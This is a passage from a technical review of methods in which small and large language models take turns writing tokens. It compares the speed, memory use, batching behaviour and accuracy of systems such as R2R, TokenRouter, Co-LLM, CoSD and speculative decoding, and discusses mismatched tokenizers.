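| Answer tokens the controller reads | 50 | 50 |
| Controller runs | 1,000 | 951 |
| Assistant runs | 50 | 50 |

The runs must happen one after another, but a model can read many tokens in a single run. *TokenRouter* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.0 milliseconds per run for Qwen3-0.6B and 27.9 for Qwen3-32B. At those speeds, the two versions would take 7.4 and 7.1 seconds, and the large model alone would take 27.9 seconds. The difference between the two versions is small, so the pattern of turns would hardly matter if switching took no time.

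With $t_S$ and $t_L$ for the time per run and $f$ for the deferral rate, the speed-up from single-token turns is at most

$$\frac{t_L}{t_S + f\,t_L}$$

This gives a limit of 3.8 at a deferral rate of 5%. The limit can never exceed 4.65 with these two models, although one has over fifty times as many parameters as the other. In Fu, Liu and colleagues' tests with this pair, R2R's router called the large model for 35% of tokens, which lowers the limit to 1.8.

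Taking turns can save time while saving almost no arithmetic. A model does about as much arithmetic to read a token as to write one, so with 50 short turns the assistant still does 99% of the arithmetic it would need to write the whole answer. Du, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Token Cost?*, found the same pattern on MATH-500. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters handed over to one with 72 billion whenever the probability of its top token was below 0.99. The pair needed 98% as much arithmetic as the large model alone, yet the projected time per answer fell from 19.0 to 7.6 seconds. That would benefit someone with a mostly idle machine much more than a busy service whose processors already work near capacity.

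Two models also need more memory than one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, BACO, which switches between a pretrained and an aligned model, used 29.2 GiB, while the aligned model alone used 15.1 GiB. BACO generated 19.2 tokens per second, compared with 40.0 for the aligned model alone. Averaging both models' predictions at every token was about as fast as BACO, at 20.1 tokens per second, so turn-taking saved no time over averaging in this unoptimised program.

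### Serving many requests at once

A server normally processes several requests together. A large model spends most of each run fetching its parameters from memory, so it can extend four answers in little more time than one. Turn-taking breaks up these batches, since one answer may need the large model while the other three need the small one. If the server keeps all four answers in step, the small model sits idle during every large-model run. If the server instead starts the large model as soon as one answer needs it, the next answer to need it has to wait for that run to end.

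Suppose a large-model run takes 28 milliseconds, and a second request arrives 5 milliseconds after the first. If the first starts immediately, it takes 28 milliseconds, and the second takes 51 because it has to wait for the first run to finish. If the first waits so that both can share a run, they take 33 and 28 milliseconds, and the large model runs once instead of twice.

TokenRouter uses this kind of delay. Each model has its own server and queue, so the small model can continue with other answers while one waits for the large model. The small model's server keeps the waiting answer's cache and adds the new token when the large model returns it. The large model starts only when a set number of requests have gathered. Fu, Liu and colleagues calculate the best number from the load, the deferral rate and the two models' speeds, and their result matched the best measured setting at every load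 they tested.

Keeping the cache ready matters for speed. When two ordinary model servers were connected instead, each step on the small model's side took about 37 milliseconds, of which running the model took only 1.6. The server spent most of the remaining time finding the stored cache for each returning answer and updating its records.

The table shows tokens per second with one request and with four at a time. "Original" is the code that each method's developers released. R-Stitch has no released code. It hands uncertain tokens to the large model and confident ones back to the small model.

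| Method | Large model alone, 1 request | Original | TokenRouter | Large model alone, 4 requests | Original | TokenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | 40 | 55 | 106 | 145 | 90 | 245 |
| CITER | 34 | 14 | 51 | 124 | 17 | 149 |
| Co-LLM | 36 | 3 | 29 | 135 | 3 | 76 |
| R-Stitch | 41 | – | 56 | 150 | – | 141 |

R2R's developers had reported that it was 2.8 times as fast as R1-32B. In these tests, their code was 1.4 times as fast with one request and slower than R1-32B with four at once. Several researchers worked on both R2R and TokenRouter, so the lower result didn't come from a rival team. TokenRouter came close to the original claim with one request, at 2.6 times the large model's speed, but was only 1.7 times as fast with four. The large model gains more from batching than the pair does, so TokenRouter's advantage should shrink further as the load grows. Fu, Liu and colleagues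 tested TokenRouter with up to 16 requests, far fewer than commercial services handle, and compared it with the large model alone only at one and four.

Co-LLM was slower than its large model alone in every condition of a test that used Llama-7B and Llama-70B on grade-school maths, even though Shen and colleagues had reported a deferral rate of only 10% on that task. One reason is that the controller, a tenth of the assistant's size, has to run at every position.

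Tokens per second can also be misleading, because different systems write answers of different lengths. With four requests, R-Stitch wrote slightly fewer tokens per second than its large model but finished each answer in 151 seconds instead of 361, because its answers were shorter. The time saved is useful only if the shorter answers are as good, and the speed comparison doesn't include accuracy.

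The paper reports that TokenRouter is 2 to 64 times faster than other ways of running the same turn-taking methods. Much of that speed-up comes from ordinary engineering, which raised R2R's speed from 135 to 231 tokens per second with eight requests. The new scheduling raised it further to 372. Running the two models on separate machines with a fast connection slowed R2R by only 12%, because the machines exchange tokens and never caches.

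### Drafting and checking when the output may change

Speculative decoding avoids many of these problems because the large model checks several tokens in one run. Its usual rule preserves the large model's output, but the same procedure can produce different output under other rules.

*Speculative Ensemble* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies speculative decoding to blended predictions. The published version, *Fast Large Language Model Collaborative Decoding via Speculation*, calls the method Collaborative decoding via Speculation. One model drafts tokens, the other processes the draft, and the program calculates the blended probability $r(x)$ at each position. It keeps a token with probability $\min(1, r(x)/q(x))$, where $q(x)$ is the drafting model's probability. The finished text has exactly the same probability distribution as text sampled directly from the blend.

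In the earlier example, the draft distribution is (0.6, 0.4) and the target is (0.3, 0.7). If their equal average, (0.45, 0.55), replaces the target, the program keeps 85% of draft tokens instead of 70%. When the drafting model has weight $\lambda$ in an average, the program keeps at least a share $\lambda$ of draft tokens, because the average can't fall below $\lambda q(x)$.

When the checking model accepts a whole draft, it has also predicted the token after it. This token comes from one model and not from the blend, so the program treats it as a new draft for the other model to check. The two models then alternate. If they are the same size, draft one token at a time and have a proportion $\alpha$ of their drafts accepted, the speed-up over ordinary blending is

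$$\frac{2}{2-\alpha}$$

An equal average guarantees an $\alpha$ of at least 0.5, and therefore a speed-up of at least 1.33. Measured speed-ups were 1.34 to 1.62 for pairs of similar models with up to 7 billion parameters, and 1.11 to 2.23 for contrastive decoding. With three models, the range was 1.27 to 1.85, while plain speculative decoding made the same blend slightly slower. These speed-ups are all relative to ordinary blending, which takes about twice as long as running one of two equal models. Even a perfect acceptance rate would therefore only bring the pair back to the speed of a single model, so blending is worthwhile only if it produces better answers.

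CoSD, the method in *Speculate, then Collaborate*, uses drafts to decide which model should write each token. The first model drafts a passage, and the second, called the assistant, processes it in one run. A fixed rule or a small decision tree then compares the two models' token probabilities. At the first position where the rule or tree selects the assistant's token, the program replaces the drafted token, discards the rest of the draft and starts a new one. *Speculate, then Collaborate* reports accuracy up to 10% better than that of existing methods. The version that beat Co-LLM uses the fixed rule.

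Checking gives the rule more information than a Co-LLM controller has, but it requires a moderate number of extra assistant runs. If the rule replaces one token in twenty and drafts have ten tokens, each assistant run yields about eight tokens on average. A 1,000-token answer then takes about 125 assistant runs. A controller that could identify the 50 replaced tokens in advance would need only 50 runs.

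Su and colleagues use entropy-aware rejection to discard tokens on which both models agree, because related models can share a mistake. If both models have high entropy and share at least four of their five most likely tokens, the program forbids the drafted token and the large model chooses another.

| System | Average over six benchmarks (%) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B alone | 49.4 | 14.1 |
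| Ordinary speculative decoding, Qwen2.5-7B drafting | 48.6 | 18.2 |
| Entropy-aware rejection, Qwen2.5-7B drafting | 52.9 | 17.1 |

The table gives a reason to doubt the faster system's 3.5-point gain. All three systems always took the most likely permitted token, so ordinary speculative decoding should have produced the same text as the 32-billion-parameter model, apart from rounding. Yet their GPQA scores differed by 3.5 points. Three-quarters of the new method's total gain comes from GPQA and from AIME, where it solved two more problems out of 30. With a 72-billion-parameter target, the average gain was 1.8 points.

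*Beyond the Target* (2026) replaces fixed rules like these with a learned policy that chooses between the draft and target tokens.

### When models split words differently

Checking a draft token by token is simple only if both models split text the same way. Llama splits "nivolumab" into "n", "iv", "ol" and "umab". Suppose the other model splits it into "niv", "olum" and "ab". If Llama's turn ends after "ol", the other model receives "nivol", which it might split into "niv" and "ol". Those two tokens rarely or never start this word in its training data, so it may predict the next token poorly. If Llama then writes "umab", the other model's split changes to "niv", "olum" and "ab", and it has to discard the end of its cache and process that part again.

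The simplest remedy is to pair models that share a vocabulary, usually from the same family. This isn't always enough. Wang and colleagues found that a pretrained model and its aligned version sometimes split punctuation and rare words differently. BACO therefore lets the models switch only at the end of a word, so the model that starts a word or a formatting mark must finish it. Nudging likewise inserts whole words, and methods with long segments can end each turn at a word or sentence boundary.

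In the Opdualag sentence, BACO's rule of finishing every word would raise the deferral rate from 17% to 67% if Llama needed only the first piece of each drug name.

Converting both models' predictions to bytes, as in the byte-level version of proxy tuning, also solves the problem, but it requires access to those predictions. When an API returns only text, the workable remedies are to switch after complete words or to use longer segments. BACO's rules for punctuation and function words also work without probabilities, but its uncertainty rule needs them, as do CoSD, entropy-aware rejection and Collaborative decoding via Speculation.

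Even the text-only rules may be impractical over an API. BACO's punctuation rule checks the next token from both models, so it would need a call at almost every word, and each call would have to include the whole prefix. Longer segments avoid most of those calls, as long as the API can continue a half-written answer.

### How much can a small model write?

All this overhead would be easier to justify if a small model could write nearly everything. To measure how much one could write, Du and colleagues took correct answers by Qwen2.5-72B and had 15 models from three families predict each token from the tokens before it. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, matched the answer's token 92–95% of the time on two maths tests and one programming test.

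The remaining tokens are hard to identify from their appearance. Longer words needed slightly larger models and digits slightly smaller ones, but these features, together with a word's frequency and position, explained only about 3% of the variation. Still, different model families tended to have difficulty at the same positions.

Continuing a correct answer is much easier for a small model than writing one from the start, so Du and colleagues let small models continue from the middle of a correct answer before Qwen2.5-72B took over again. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with Qwen2.5-72B continuing alone.

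| Tokens written by the small model | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

A model that matches 93% of tokens would match 64 in a row only about 1% of the time if its misses were independent. Yet accuracy fell by only 9 points, so most departures from the original answer must be harmless or recoverable. When the large model did not return, accuracy fell by 38 points. A small model can apparently write most of an answer if a stronger one often takes over again, but that pattern requires the most switches.

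Du and colleagues also tested how well a nearly ideal controller would do on MATH-500. The controller was given, in advance, the places where Qwen2.5-0.5B would match an answer by Qwen2.5-72B, and it called the large model everywhere else. They projected the times from published speeds for single requests and left out the time needed to switch between models.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Projected seconds | Arithmetic (trillion operations) |
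|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B alone | 28.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 72B alone | 69.2 | 19.0 | 102 |
| Turn-taking by confidence | 68.4 | 7.6 | 100 |
| Turn-taking with advance knowledge | 69.6 | 5.1 | 97 |
| Speculative decoding, 16-token drafts | 69.0 | 5.0 | 154 |
| Speculative decoding with advance knowledge | 69.4 | 4.0 | 112 |

An ideal controller with advance knowledge cut the time for turn-taking by a third, so there is room for better controllers. But ordinary speculative decoding was just as fast without that knowledge. The comparison somewhat understates the ideal controller's speed, because in 100 of the 500 answers the text drifted from the reference and the large model had to write the rest. Still, if the only aim is to reproduce a large model's answers more quickly, speculative decoding is a strong alternative that needs no trained controller. Turn-taking's clearest advantage here is that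 it takes less computation, since speculative decoding with 16-token drafts needed about 50% more than the large model alone. On a busy server, that extra computation could cancel much of speculative decoding's gain in speed.
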